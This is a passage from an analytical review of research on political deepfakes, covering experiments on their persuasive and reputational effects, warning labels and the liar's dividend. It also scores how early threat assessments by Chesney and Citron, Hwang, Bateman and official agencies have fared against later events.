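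Video also had little advantage in most other comparisons. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies and found only six that compared deepfakes with other forms of misinformation. In four, deepfakes were no more credible than text or no better at creating false memories. In the other two, participants rated deepfakes as more credible and vivid.

Better-made deepfakes may create more false memories. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*, an Irish experiment with 443 people, tested political deepfakes that a first-year student had quickly made with online tools. According to PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, 6 percent of participants falsely remembered the invented event after reading about it, 14 percent after a homemade audio or video fake, and 25 percent after a better fake from a paid service. The deepfakes had a modest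 effect on political attitudes for one of the two stories and none for the other.

Forgers also face a tradeoff between making a deepfake damaging and making it believable. When Barari and colleagues later asked participants to pick out the fakes, 89 percent recognized a deepfake of Donald Trump announcing his resignation. Only 21 percent recognized one of Hillary Clinton making a mild point about her opponent's tax plan, which would have done her little harm.

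### Thinking worse of the person shown

Barari and colleagues also asked participants to rate Warren from 0 to 100. In the earlier version of the paper, people who saw the deepfake rated her 4.5 points lower than people who saw no fake and 2.9 points lower than people who read the headline. The second difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Its 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the published test result, runs from about 6 points lower to almost no difference. The experiment therefore did not show that video does more damage than text, but it did not rule out a moderate extra effect.

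*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 people in which fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially damaged politicians' reputations, while text-only fakes did not. Video may do more harm with some scandals than with others.

The damage can also depend on who sees the fake. Dobber, Metoui and colleagues (2020), in *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*, made a deepfake of a Dutch politician and tested it on 278 people. Participants who saw it thought worse of him than the control group did, but no worse of his party. The kind of voters the fake was tailored to thought worse of both him and his party. That last result is tentative because the sample was small and the targeted group was smaller still.

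A deepfake can make viewers think less of the person in it even if they don't believe it. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and three colleagues surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times within a week in 2021. American participants saw either a genuine speech or a deepfake in which Nancy Pelosi sympathized with the Capitol rioters. In the Dutch deepfake, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, verbally attacked immigrants.

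Participants in both countries found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, but their opinions of the two politicians still fell, most of all among people who had supported them. Their views on the riot and other issues did not change. Seeing the clip a second time lowered Americans' opinions further but did not make the clip more believable. By the end of the week, opinions had mostly recovered.

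Fact-checks made Hameleers's participants believe the videos even less but did not repair the politicians' reputations. In Dan's experiment, fact-checks reduced the harm. Hameleers's participants already doubted the clips, so a correction may have added little.

### A synthetic speaker with an ordinary argument

Amacher, Banner and colleagues asked 632 Americans how they would vote on an invented housing-assistance measure, showed each of them a real or AI-generated video for or against it, and then asked again. Their Utah Valley University report, *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security* (2026), found that opinions moved about as much after the AI videos as after the real ones. Only 16.4 percent of the people who had seen an AI video identified it as one. Banner told KSL that this showed how successful deepfake disinformation could be (*AI deepfake media can sway public opinion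 as effectively as real media*, 2026).

The experiment suggests only that a synthetic speaker can present an argument about as well as a human, not that a forged event changes votes. The researchers ignored the direction of each change in opinion, so random wavering counted as influence. If four people answer 4, 4, 2 and 2 on a scale and later answer 3, 5, 1 and 3, the average opinion has not moved, but the average change by this measure is one point. The study also had no group that watched no video, which would have shown how much people waver anyway. With roughly 316 people on each side, it would probably have missed any difference between real and AI videos smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the typical spread of people's answers.

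### Videos that carry a warning

Disclosure laws such as the EU's are based on the assumption that people can disregard a video once they know it is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In two experiments, the video showed an invented local official, John Carter, who seemed to admit taking a bribe. In the third, it showed an invented vegan influencer admitting to eating meat. Before the video, some participants read that it was a deepfake, and some read only that deepfakes exist. The table covers the two experiments that also included a real version of the video, and gives the share of participants who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

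| Video | No warning | Warning that deepfakes exist | Warning that this video is a deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Official, real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Influencer, deepfake | 87.5% | not tested | 56.0% |
| Influencer, real | 83.3% | not tested | 78.9% |

When noise from a slot machine drowned out the official's confession, only 10.4 percent judged him guilty because of the video. On a scale from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), the average guilt rating was −0.29 for that version, 2.14 for the deepfake without a warning and 0.62 for the deepfake with the specific warning. The warning removed 63 percent of the video's influence, calculated as (2.14 − 0.62) / (2.14 + 0.29). About half of the participants who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it.

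Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge another explanation. Carter exists only in the experiment's story, and participants may have answered like film viewers, who judge a character guilty while knowing that an actor plays him. A warning about a real politician might work better or worse. The groups in the Carter experiment that tested both kinds of warning were also small, with 34 to 48 people each.

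Warnings also had drawbacks. Telling people that deepfakes exist made them less sure of Carter's guilt but no more likely to think the video was fake, and it reduced the influence of the real confession too. Falsely labeling the real confession as a deepfake cut the share of people who relied on it by 24 percentage points, although the same false label made little difference for the influencer.

### Trusting genuine media less

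*Deepfakes and Disinformation* (Vaccari and Chadwick, 2020) reports the best-known experiment on whether deepfakes cause doubt, with 2,005 people in Britain. It used a BuzzFeed video in which a fake Barack Obama insults Donald Trump and the comedian Jordan Peele then reveals the trick. Two groups saw clips without the reveal, and a third saw the whole video. People who saw the clips were no more likely to believe that Obama had said it, but more of them were unsure. The researchers' Good Authority article, *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*, puts the share who were unsure at about 36 percent, compared with 27.5 percent of those who saw the whole video. Participants who were unsure also trusted news on social media less.

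The data don't fully support that article's title. Viewers of the whole video learn that the insult is fake, so the gap may exist because the reveal reduced uncertainty rather than because the clips increased it. A group that saw no video would have settled this. The researchers also didn't randomly assign uncertainty, so people who already distrusted social media may have been less sure of what they saw there.

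*False failures, real distrust* reports an experiment on how a deepfake about an infrastructure failure affected trust in government. In the United States, distrust averaged 3.48 among people who saw the fake and 3.19 in the control group, a small difference of 0.24 standard deviations. In Singapore there was no difference.

Barari and colleagues found that people often reject genuine recordings, mostly for partisan reasons. Half of Republicans but 20 percent of Democrats believed that a real recording of Obama hinting at a post-election deal with Russia's president was genuine. In the earlier version of the paper, 87 percent of Democrats but 51 percent of Republicans did the same for a real clip of Trump getting the name of Apple's chief executive wrong. Party made much less difference to how accurately people judged the deepfakes. The participants knew that some of the videos were fake,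 which gave them an excuse to reject awkward ones. The experiment can't show whether people would have rejected fewer genuine clips before deepfakes existed.

### The liar's dividend

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron gave the name "liar's dividend" to the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. In politics it would work like this:

1. A true report or genuine recording of misconduct becomes public.
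2. Many people already know that software can fake such things.
3. The politician claims that the evidence is fake.
4. Some people who would have condemned the politician become unsure, and some supporters accept the excuse.
5. The politician keeps support that silence or an apology would have lost.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar’s Dividend*, tested this in five experiments with 15,287 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned of a real scandal over embarrassing remarks by one of four former politicians, two from each party. The researchers then attributed an invented response to the politician. In one version, the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true anymore, and in another, the politician blamed political opponents. In two of the experiments, some participants watched the remarks on video and others read a transcript. The table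 shows how much each response raised support compared with silence, in standard deviations.

| Date | False claim | Scandal in text | Scandal on video |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Nobody can tell what is true | 0.19 | no reliable gain |
| February 2021 | Opponents are behind it | 0.15 | no reliable gain |
| November 2022 | Nobody can tell what is true | 0.24 | no reliable gain |
| November 2022 | Opponents are behind it | 0.21 | 0.14 |

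In the first experiment, 44 percent of people who read about the scandal and saw no response from the politician said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent when the politician falsely denied the story. Opposition fell even among supporters of the other party. In a later experiment that used only text, false denials cut the share who believed the politician had made the remarks from 44 percent to about 35 percent. No comparison with silence showed a loss of trust in the media, which was already low.

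AI may have little to do with these gains. In another of the experiments, claiming misinformation beat an apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but its advantage over a plain denial was too small to be reliable. Politicians denied newspaper stories long before anybody could fake a video. Deepfakes should make denials more plausible when the evidence is a video, but false claims of misinformation failed in three of four tests with video.

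Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, did find that politicians gained more from calling a real video a deepfake than from apologizing. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, real footage of one of two American state legislators slurring a speech, and asked them to imagine a social media post alleging that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologized. They rated the politician's leadership higher after the deepfake claim (4.39 and 4.07 out of 7 for the two politicians) than after the apology (2.97 and 3.01).

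An apology confirms the drunkenness, though, so this gap combines the benefit of lying with the harm from confessing. A stronger belief that the video was fake accounted for only 0.20 points of the 1.22-point average gap. The rest may reflect the harm from confessing. Other differences between the studies could also explain why Schiff and colleagues mostly found no gain. Grohmann and colleagues chose politicians unknown to their participants, and by 2024 people had heard more about deepfakes.

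### Real cases of crying fake

Schiff and colleagues cite two officials who dismissed genuine evidence as fake. Alfonso Dastis, Spain's foreign minister, spoke of "fake photos" when asked about images of police violence in Catalonia, and Jim Fouts, a mayor in Michigan, called recordings of his insulting remarks "phony, engineered tapes". Both did so in 2017, before the public had heard of deepfakes.

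According to Schiff and colleagues, an allegation that a video of Gabon's president looking healthy was a deepfake helped prompt a failed coup. AI had more of a role here because the accusation was specifically about a deepfake, but people already doubted the president's health, and the plotters may well have acted without the video. The Brennan Center's *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend* reports that Tesla's lawyers argued that a court should not use Elon Musk's past remarks about self-driving cars because the recordings could be deepfakes. This example doesn't show that anyone accepted the argument.

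Ching and colleagues describe broader evidence from Twitter posts about Russia's war in Ukraine. In those posts, the most common kind of misinformation about deepfakes was the claim that real footage was fake. People use the word "deepfake" to reject evidence, but we can't tell from the posts whether they would have believed the footage if deepfakes had never existed.

### The dispute over small effects

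Researchers who expect deepfakes to have small effects cite studies of political campaigns, which find that most attempts at persuasion barely move voters. A false clip also competes with everything else a person sees. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, argues that deepfakes are only one source of misinformation among many and succeed only with good timing and enough attention from a fragmented audience. On this view, misinformation was never limited by a shortage of false content, and a new fake mostly replaces an old one. Barari and colleagues' experiment fits this argument because it found similar results for video, audio and text.

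The same experiment can support more concern, because although video was no worse than text, more than 40 percent of participants accepted a scandal that never happened. Most experiments also show one fake once and question participants immediately. None of the 22 studies that Ching and colleagues reviewed included a later follow-up, so they could not have detected a "sleeper effect", in which people remember a message but forget why they discounted it. Later work found that repetition deepened the damage to Pelosi, but that the damage faded within a week. A fake released months before an election therefore seems harmless, but one released on the eve of the vote, like the false withdrawal in Buenos Aires, seems more dangerous.

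Experiments could settle the question of repetition by randomly assigning people to see no fakes, one, or many over several weeks, with matching groups for text, and questioning them again months later. They would have to be large. Detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, with the usual 80 percent chance of success, takes about

people per group = 2 × (2.8 / d)²

The number is 392 people for d = 0.2, but about 6,300 for d = 0.05, an effect that could still matter in a close election.

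The effect of timing is harder to test because researchers can't ethically deceive voters just before a real vote, but they could study fakes that others have released. With a list of the numbers dialed in the New Hampshire robocall, they could compare turnout among people who got the call and similar voters who didn't. Clearly lower turnout among recipients would show that a fake can keep people at home, but not that an AI-generated voice is more effective than a human impersonator.

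To test whether deepfakes slowly erode trust, researchers would need to show the same genuine clips to new random samples every year, with some participants hearing a plain denial and others a claim that the clip is a deepfake. If the deepfake claim became more effective relative to the plain denial as fakes spread, AI would be the likely reason. Schiff and colleagues' two video experiments are a small start. Between 2021 and 2022, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 to 8 percent, and blaming opponents began to work against video. But the later experiment also followed a national election and recruited participants from a different platform, and either could explain the change.

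## Which threat assessments the record has borne out

The first detailed threat assessments of deepfakes appeared in 2019 and 2020, so they can now be compared with six or seven years of events. Some of their claims are only that something could happen or eventually will, so they cannot be checked this way.

About a year before the 2020 US election, the security company Nisos published a study of the illicit market for synthetic media and wrote that it did not expect widespread use of deepfakes in disinformation campaigns during that election cycle. Other commentators had felt sure that deepfakes would target the election, according to Nextgov's *The Deepfake Arms Race is Heating Up* (2022). Meneses (2021) judged that Nisos had been right. Meneses attributed the outcome to more active social networks, new laws, a more aware public and the difficulty of getting access to AI, and warned that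 the same combination might not work elsewhere. The difficulty of getting access to AI has since largely disappeared.

### Chesney and Citron's catalogue of harms

The most influential early warning came from Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, published in the *California Law Review*. They imagined familiar kinds of lying, blackmail and propaganda carried out with convincing fake recordings. They listed harms to individuals and organizations, then nine kinds of harm to society, from distorted policy debates to the liar's dividend.

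Chesney and Citron's evidence was mostly about older forgeries. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, someone altered a picture of Emma González, a student who survived, so that she seemed to tear up the US Constitution instead of a shooting target. Many people believed the picture, but journalists exposed it quickly because the original was easy to find and the forgery was poor. Chesney and Citron expected later fakes to lack those weaknesses.

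Chesney and Citron's predictions about individuals have held up best. Based on surveys of earlier image-based abuse, they expected most victims of sexual deepfakes to be women. They also expected blackmailers to demand money or real nude images. Both have happened. They foresaw fake recordings of kidnapped relatives too, which scammers now use in "distress" scams, though the losses Americans report from these are small.

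Chesney and Citron's most useful idea about threats to society as a whole was the "decisional chokepoint", a short period in which people make a choice they can't take back. They drew it from a genuine video of the football player Laremy Tunsill smoking marijuana, which somebody released in 2016 just as the professional draft was about to begin. The video may have cost him as much as $16 million. In 2025, false announcements that candidates had withdrawn from elections in Buenos Aires and Ireland were timed in the same way, shortly before people voted.

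Chesney and Citron wrote that well-timed fakes were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later". Nobody has shown that a deepfake has decided an election. The prediction has no deadline, so it can't be proven wrong, and polls are too imprecise to confirm it.

Several of their more dramatic scenarios, such as a fake that sets off a riot or a panic about a missile, also lack a well-documented case. Simpler methods have already done this kind of damage. CSIS's *Trust Your Eyes?* describes riots in India in June 2018 that killed eight people after a video of supposed child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp. Someone had miscaptioned footage from a Pakistani child safety campaign, which required no AI.

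Chesney and Citron were pessimistic about detecting deepfakes, and mostly right. They thought it foolish to count on a scalable and reliable detector, and pointed out that detection software on social media platforms would do little for the victim of a fake that only a few people receive.

### Hwang's forecast from the technical literature

Tim Hwang's 2020 report for Georgetown started from machine learning research papers rather than possible crimes. Hwang concluded that crude deepfakes would become easier to make, but that detection could keep them "largely at bay". He expected the greater threat over time to come from deepfakes that technically skilled actors tailored to a particular purpose.

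*Deepfakes* (Hwang, 2020), a parallel paper for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, explained the reasoning. Popular apps fill the internet with examples that detectors can train on, so their fakes are the easiest to detect. A model built for one operation leaves no examples in advance, and its owner can hold the fake back until a crucial moment. Investigators then have to examine it by hand while it spreads. Hwang thought governments, companies and even moderately wealthy individuals could afford such a model, since one leading research team had used eight processors costing a few thousand dollars each.

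Chesney, Citron and Farid disputed the optimistic half of this argument in *All's Clear for Deepfakes* (May 2020). In their experience with spam, viruses and photo forgery, defenders struggle to keep up. They also doubted Hwang's expectation that bans on the major platforms would push deepfakes onto sites with few users, because platforms have to find and judge a fake before they can remove it, and most posts have their effect within hours.

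Chesney and colleagues added that deepfakes were already doing serious harm that most people didn't see. In April 2018, a sexual deepfake of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub spread across India. Strangers sent her death and rape threats and published her home address, and she stopped writing for months. The article's claim that the video reached more than half of India's mobile phones within 48 hours is hard to believe, since that would be hundreds of millions of devices, but the harm to Ayyub doesn't depend on that figure.

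#### Were crude fakes kept at bay?

Hwang correctly predicted that crude fakes would become easy to make. He also predicted that detection would contain them, which has not happened so far. Free detectors did little better than guessing on fakes that circulated in 2024. His reasoning was still partly sound, since retraining on such fakes greatly improved some detectors, as one would expect if they had lacked examples.

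The forecast left out how quickly the popular tools would change, and how much compression, logos and subtitles would reduce the accuracy of a detector, even one trained on the tool that made the fake. It also assumed that someone would run the detector, which doesn't happen during an ordinary phone call, and that exposing a fake would end the harm, which it doesn't for sexual deepfakes. The hope that major platforms would push deepfakes to the margins looks weakest after the Grok episode, in which a large platform's own chatbot made the images.

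#### Were tailored fakes the greater threat?

The record gives little support for this so far. The New Hampshire robocall used a commercial cloning service, the Zelensky surrender video was crude, and Russian operators relied on actors in 2024 and on forged documents in 2026.

The well-documented case closest to Hwang's tailored fake is probably the video conference that deceived the Arup employee with prepared likenesses of particular colleagues. But its makers were criminals after money, not a state spreading disinformation, and they seem to have used public recordings that anyone could collect. Hwang's claim might yet come true, since he attached no date to it. A very good tailored fake might also go unrecognized, so the absence of known cases is weaker evidence against his claim than it looks.

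Hwang seemed to doubt that skilled actors would hurry to use deepfakes. According to ETCentric's *Quality of Deepfakes and Textfakes Increase Potential Impact*, he noted that Russia's Internet Research Agency achieved a lot with cheap labor and probably had little to gain from small AI projects. His doubt has held up, since AI helped the Russian campaign of 2026 mainly with paperwork.

#### The three constraints

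Hwang expected limited data, training time and the wish to avoid attribution to hold back even skilled actors. The first two constraints have nearly disappeared. In 2020 he wrote that the quality of a deepfake falls when recordings of the person are scarce, which at the time gave private people some protection. Current systems clone a voice from a few seconds of speech and animate a face from one photograph, with no new training by the user.

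Attribution still matters, but in a different way. A custom model could point investigators to its maker, while a widely used one makes its user harder to identify. That protection is weaker if the tool runs on a company's servers. OpenAI could describe the Russian and Iranian campaigns of 2026 because the operators had typed their requests into ChatGPT. An operator can avoid this by running a downloadable model, though the output is usually worse.

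The NATO paper also describes a limit that no longer holds. Hwang called deepfake models "puppets" with no grasp of context, which would need people to write a believable script and judge the setting. Chatbots now write scripts, and video generators produce the setting. Hwang concluded from this limit that investigators could check where a video came from and whether other evidence supported it, and they still can, however realistic the video looks.

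#### The four recommendations

Hwang's Georgetown report ended with four proposals.

1. A deepfake "zoo": platforms, researchers and companies would gather synthetic media as it appeared online and make it freely available for training detectors.
2. Better tracking of capabilities: researchers would agree on common standards for reporting progress in generative models, so that analysts could tell what a disinformation campaign was able to do.
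3. Cheap, widespread detection: governments and philanthropists would pay to turn research into easy apps, and journalists and other likely targets would get regular training.
4. "Radioactive" data: owners of public datasets would add faint marks to them, so that any model trained on the data would produce fakes that software could recognize.

Others have since done things that resemble the first and third proposals, though there is no evidence that they were following Hwang. Deepfake-Eval-2024 is a small zoo of deepfakes, but it is a snapshot, and detectors need a steady supply of new fakes. BitMind keeps collecting them through its contest, for its own product. TrueMedia.org offered the public free deepfake checks, and California now requires large AI companies to provide free detection tools.

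The fourth proposal was the most ambitious and had the least research behind it. The Facebook research that Hwang cited in the NATO paper addressed a related task, detecting whether a model had been trained on a given dataset. Lawmakers have instead required companies to mark what their generators produce. A forger can evade either approach, by using unmarked data or a generator that adds no watermark. Hwang accepted that skilled actors could avoid marked data but thought that having to gather their own would at least slow them down. It would slow them less now that so many trained models are free to download.

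The list in the NATO paper was partly different. In it, Hwang called for research into how audiences respond to realistic fakes, including whether knowing about deepfakes makes people doubt genuine media. Psychologists and political scientists have since done a good deal of that research. Hwang also warned that deepfakes might distract from other uses of machine learning, such as chatbots that run large numbers of fake identities. The FBI describes a similar use by scammers, who generate thousands of conversations with AI, though to get money rather than votes.

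### Bateman's ten scenarios

Bateman, writing for the financial world, judged how much worse synthetic media would make each of ten established schemes. More than 30 experts from finance, technology and regulation discussed an early draft and disagreed sharply. Some ranked deepfakes among the industry's top technology problems, while others thought existing safeguards would adapt.

Four scenarios used private channels: identity theft, imposter scams, extortion and payment fraud. The other six were public: stock manipulation through fabricated events, stock manipulation through bot networks, a bank run, a flash crash, a fake government announcement, and large numbers of fake comments on proposed regulations.

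A Harvard student with modest programming skills had already tried the last of these in 2019, spending less than $100 to generate 1,001 comments on a real US proposal. They made up 55 percent of the 1,810 comments the agency had received, and human reviewers couldn't tell them from the others. Bateman still doubted that mass fake comments would change many rules, because agencies give far more weight to comments from well-known organizations.

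#### Low threat, and no danger to the system

In 2020, Bateman judged the financial threat from synthetic media to be low, with no serious danger to the stability of global markets or healthy national ones. He reasoned that total losses would have to exceed those from most other financial crime before they could affect a whole economy. They remain far below that level. US complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million in reported losses in 2025, about 4 percent of the losses from internet crime. Even if the true figure were a hundred times larger, it would be only about 0.3 percent of the roughly $30 trillion US economy.

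His benchmark for sudden shocks was a 2013 attack in which the Syrian Electronic Army hijacked the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. The S&P 500 lost $136 billion in value in three minutes and recovered in the next three.

On 22 May 2023, Twitter accounts, some with paid verification badges, spread an apparently AI-generated picture of black smoke beside a building they said was the Pentagon. The local fire department soon denied there had been an explosion. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.3 percent and recovered within minutes, though the picture may not have caused the whole dip. The picture showed no identifiable person, so it was synthetic media but not a deepfake.

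The 2013 tweet was one sentence of plain text, but it moved the index by about 1 percent, roughly three times as far as the Pentagon image did, because of the account it appeared on. For calm conditions, this supports Bateman's view that markets resist disinformation whatever the technique. He thought emerging economies and countries already in a financial crisis were more exposed, and the Pentagon image did not test this.

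#### Voice phishing and the crime he left out

Bateman asked policymakers to prioritize three techniques that recurred across his scenarios. These were phone calls in a cloned voice, fabricated private remarks, and networks of social media accounts with AI-made faces and posts. All three have appeared, but the last two mostly in politics. The fake Slovak recording of Michal Šimečka is a clear example of fabricated private remarks.

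Voice phishing was a reasonable priority for companies. Bateman also foresaw live deepfake video calls in which poor picture quality would hide the flaws. But he imagined criminals typing each reply during a phone call, which soon became outdated because live voice conversion now lets them speak.

Investment fraud, which accounts for 71 percent of the AI-related losses in the FBI's figures, is missing from Bateman's list. Bateman did imagine fake celebrity endorsements, but as a way to push up a company's share price. Criminals found it simpler to lure victims with them and take their money directly.

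### Official assessments and their wording

GAO's *Deepfakes* (2020), an early two-page brief from the US Congress's audit office, reported that deepfakes had so far been used mainly for non-consensual pornography and said they "could" influence elections. The first claim was accurate, but later events could not prove the second wrong because it said only that influence was possible.

*Facing reality?* (2022), a report from Europol, the EU police agency, rested on desk research and consultation with police experts, according to Thompson (2022), *Concerns deepfake technology could become staple tool for organised crime*. The report's best-known claim is the one in Thompson's title. Criminal groups do use deepfakes, and impersonating a chief executive, one of Europol's examples, has produced at least one huge theft. But deepfakes still look like one tool among many for these groups, and the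 claim includes no date or quantity to check.

PhilSTAR Life's *Deepfake crimes on the rise* quotes Europol's view that an automatic detection system would probably never be perfect but might be worth more than manual inspection. The first part is correct. The second isn't yet true for disputed material, because careful human experts with time to search for the original probably beat the best commercial products of 2024, although software is much faster.

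In *Cyber Threats to Canada's Democratic Process* (2025), Communications Security Establishment Canada, the country's signals intelligence agency, judged it "very unlikely" that disinformation or AI-enabled cyber activity would fundamentally undermine the next general election. The report, an update from the agency's Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, drew on classified and public reporting up to 27 January 2025. Its summary puts the chance at roughly 10 to 30 percent, but its chart gives 10 to 24 percent for "very unlikely" and 25 to 39 percent for "unlikely".

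Either range is less reassuring than the phrase "very unlikely." A one-in-five chance of losing the integrity of a national election is a large risk, and most readers would probably take the phrase to mean a much smaller one.

Canadians voted on 28 April 2025, and there is no public evidence that fakes undermined the result. That fits the agency's forecast but is only weak evidence for it. Suppose the agency meant that fakes had a 20 percent chance of undermining the result, and a more alarmed analyst had said 60 percent. An election that fakes did not undermine would then have been 80 percent likely under the agency's forecast and 40 percent likely under the analyst's, so the outcome favors the agency by only two to one.

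The agency found 102 reported cases of generative AI being used to try to influence 41 of the 151 elections held in 2023 and 2024. Its previous update had found one case between 2021 and 2023. The increase partly reflects closer attention, but chatbots and image generators had also reached the public in between. The agency judged that most foreign AI content likely gains little visibility, which matches what researchers found in the British and European elections of 2024. It also reported sexual deepfakes of politicians, almost all of them women, and judged that someone had likely used such material to sabotage a candidate in at least one case.

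The agency attributes billions of dollars' worth of fraud to criminals who use deepfaked voices or video calls, which is doubtful. The FBI's total for all complaints that mentioned AI was less than one billion dollars in 2025, though it covers mainly American victims and only what they noticed.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 takes the broadest view. It treats scams, blackmail and sexual imagery as well-documented harms but concedes that good data on their frequency is scarce. That is a fair description of the evidence, and the report's reliance on the 96 percent figure from 2019 illustrates the scarcity.

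### The sceptics

Before the 2024 elections, Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to an atomic bomb that could change voters' preferences, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argued that such fears had been overblown. They had said the same in 2023, before the votes took place, so they deserve credit for the forecast.

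Simon and Altay rely mainly on evidence about persuasion in general. One analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections, and nine further experiments by the same researchers gave consistent results. A campaign that showed advertisements to two million persuadable voters for eight months produced only small changes in turnout. When researchers removed political ads from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election, they found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates.

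Commercial advertising also seems to have small effects. Across 751 estimates of short-term effects, the average elasticity was 0.12, meaning that 10 percent more spending on advertising raises sales by about 1.2 percent. If professionals with large budgets have so little effect, an anonymous account with a fake video probably has less.

This is strong evidence that deepfakes don't easily change political loyalties, but weaker evidence about lies that can change votes without changing loyalties. For example, someone who believes her candidate has withdrawn can vote for another without changing her political views. Ordinary advertisements also rarely contain complete fabrications, and many participants in Barari and colleagues' experiment believed one. The argument covers only elections, so it doesn't address harms that can occur without changing any votes, such as a woman leaving politics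 because of a sexual deepfake.

The 2026 midterms further challenged the sceptics' position, because campaigns spent far more on AI ads than in 2024. That spending shows wider use, but Simon and Altay's claim was about effects, and nobody has yet measured the effects of those ads.

### Counts by detection companies

Companies that sell detection software publish counts of the fakes that people have found, which don't directly measure the consequences. Deeptrace introduced its 2019 count by warning that every digital communication channel was at risk of being subverted, but almost all the fakes it counted were pornography. Its data therefore supported a warning about the abuse of women much better than one about communication channels.

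Later companies have preferred to report percentage increases in fakes, which may reflect only growth in their own business. Suppose a vendor checks one million selfies in a year and finds 100 fakes, then wins new customers and finds 500 fakes among five million selfies the next year. It can truthfully announce a 400 percent increase, although it found one fake per 10,000 selfies in both years. The number of fakes per million checks would be far more useful, especially with an estimate of how many the software misses.

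These counts can still correct a forecast. Bateman, the GAO, and Chesney and colleagues all used the finding that most deepfakes were pornographic, which drew attention to a harm that was already happening. A count is misleading when readers treat it as a measure of damage or keep using it after conditions have changed.

### Forecasts and outcomes compared

Several assessments contain both a well-supported claim and a speculative one, so the table lists some of them twice. The last column gives the basis for each claim at publication.

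| Assessment | Date | Basis | Main claim | Outcome so far | Claim rested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chesney and Citron | 2019 | Scenarios and legal analysis | Most victims of sexual deepfakes will be women | Borne out | Data on earlier abuse |
| Chesney and Citron | 2019 | Scenarios and legal analysis | A fake will sooner or later tip an election | No proven case | Conjecture |
| Nisos | 2019 | Study of the illicit market | No widespread use in the 2020 US election | Borne out | Data |
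| Deeptrace | 2019 | Count of online videos | Nearly all deepfake videos are pornographic | Probably true of most in 2019, now out of date | Data, unevenly collected |
| Hwang | 2020 | Technical literature | Detection can keep crude fakes largely at bay | Wrong so far | Technical reasoning |
| Hwang | 2020 | Technical literature | Tailored fakes by skilled actors will be the greater threat | Little sign of it | Technical reasoning |
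| Bateman | 2020 | Ten scenarios compared with existing crimes | No serious danger to global financial stability | Borne out, but not tested in a crisis | Data on earlier market shocks |
| Bateman | 2020 | Ten scenarios compared with existing crimes | Voice phishing deserves priority | Real, but investment fraud cost more | Technical reasoning and a few cases |
| Europol | 2022 | Desk research and police experts | Deepfakes could become a staple tool of organized crime | In use, extent unknown | Conjecture from early cases |
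| Communications Security Establishment Canada | 2025 | Classified and public reporting | AI and disinformation very unlikely to undermine the next election | Consistent with one election | Data and expert judgment |
| Simon and Altay | 2025 | Review of research | Fears about AI and elections are overblown | Fits 2024, effects in 2026 unmeasured | Data on persuasion |
| International AI Safety Report | 2026 | Review of research | Harms are documented, their frequency is not | Still true | Data, some of it old |
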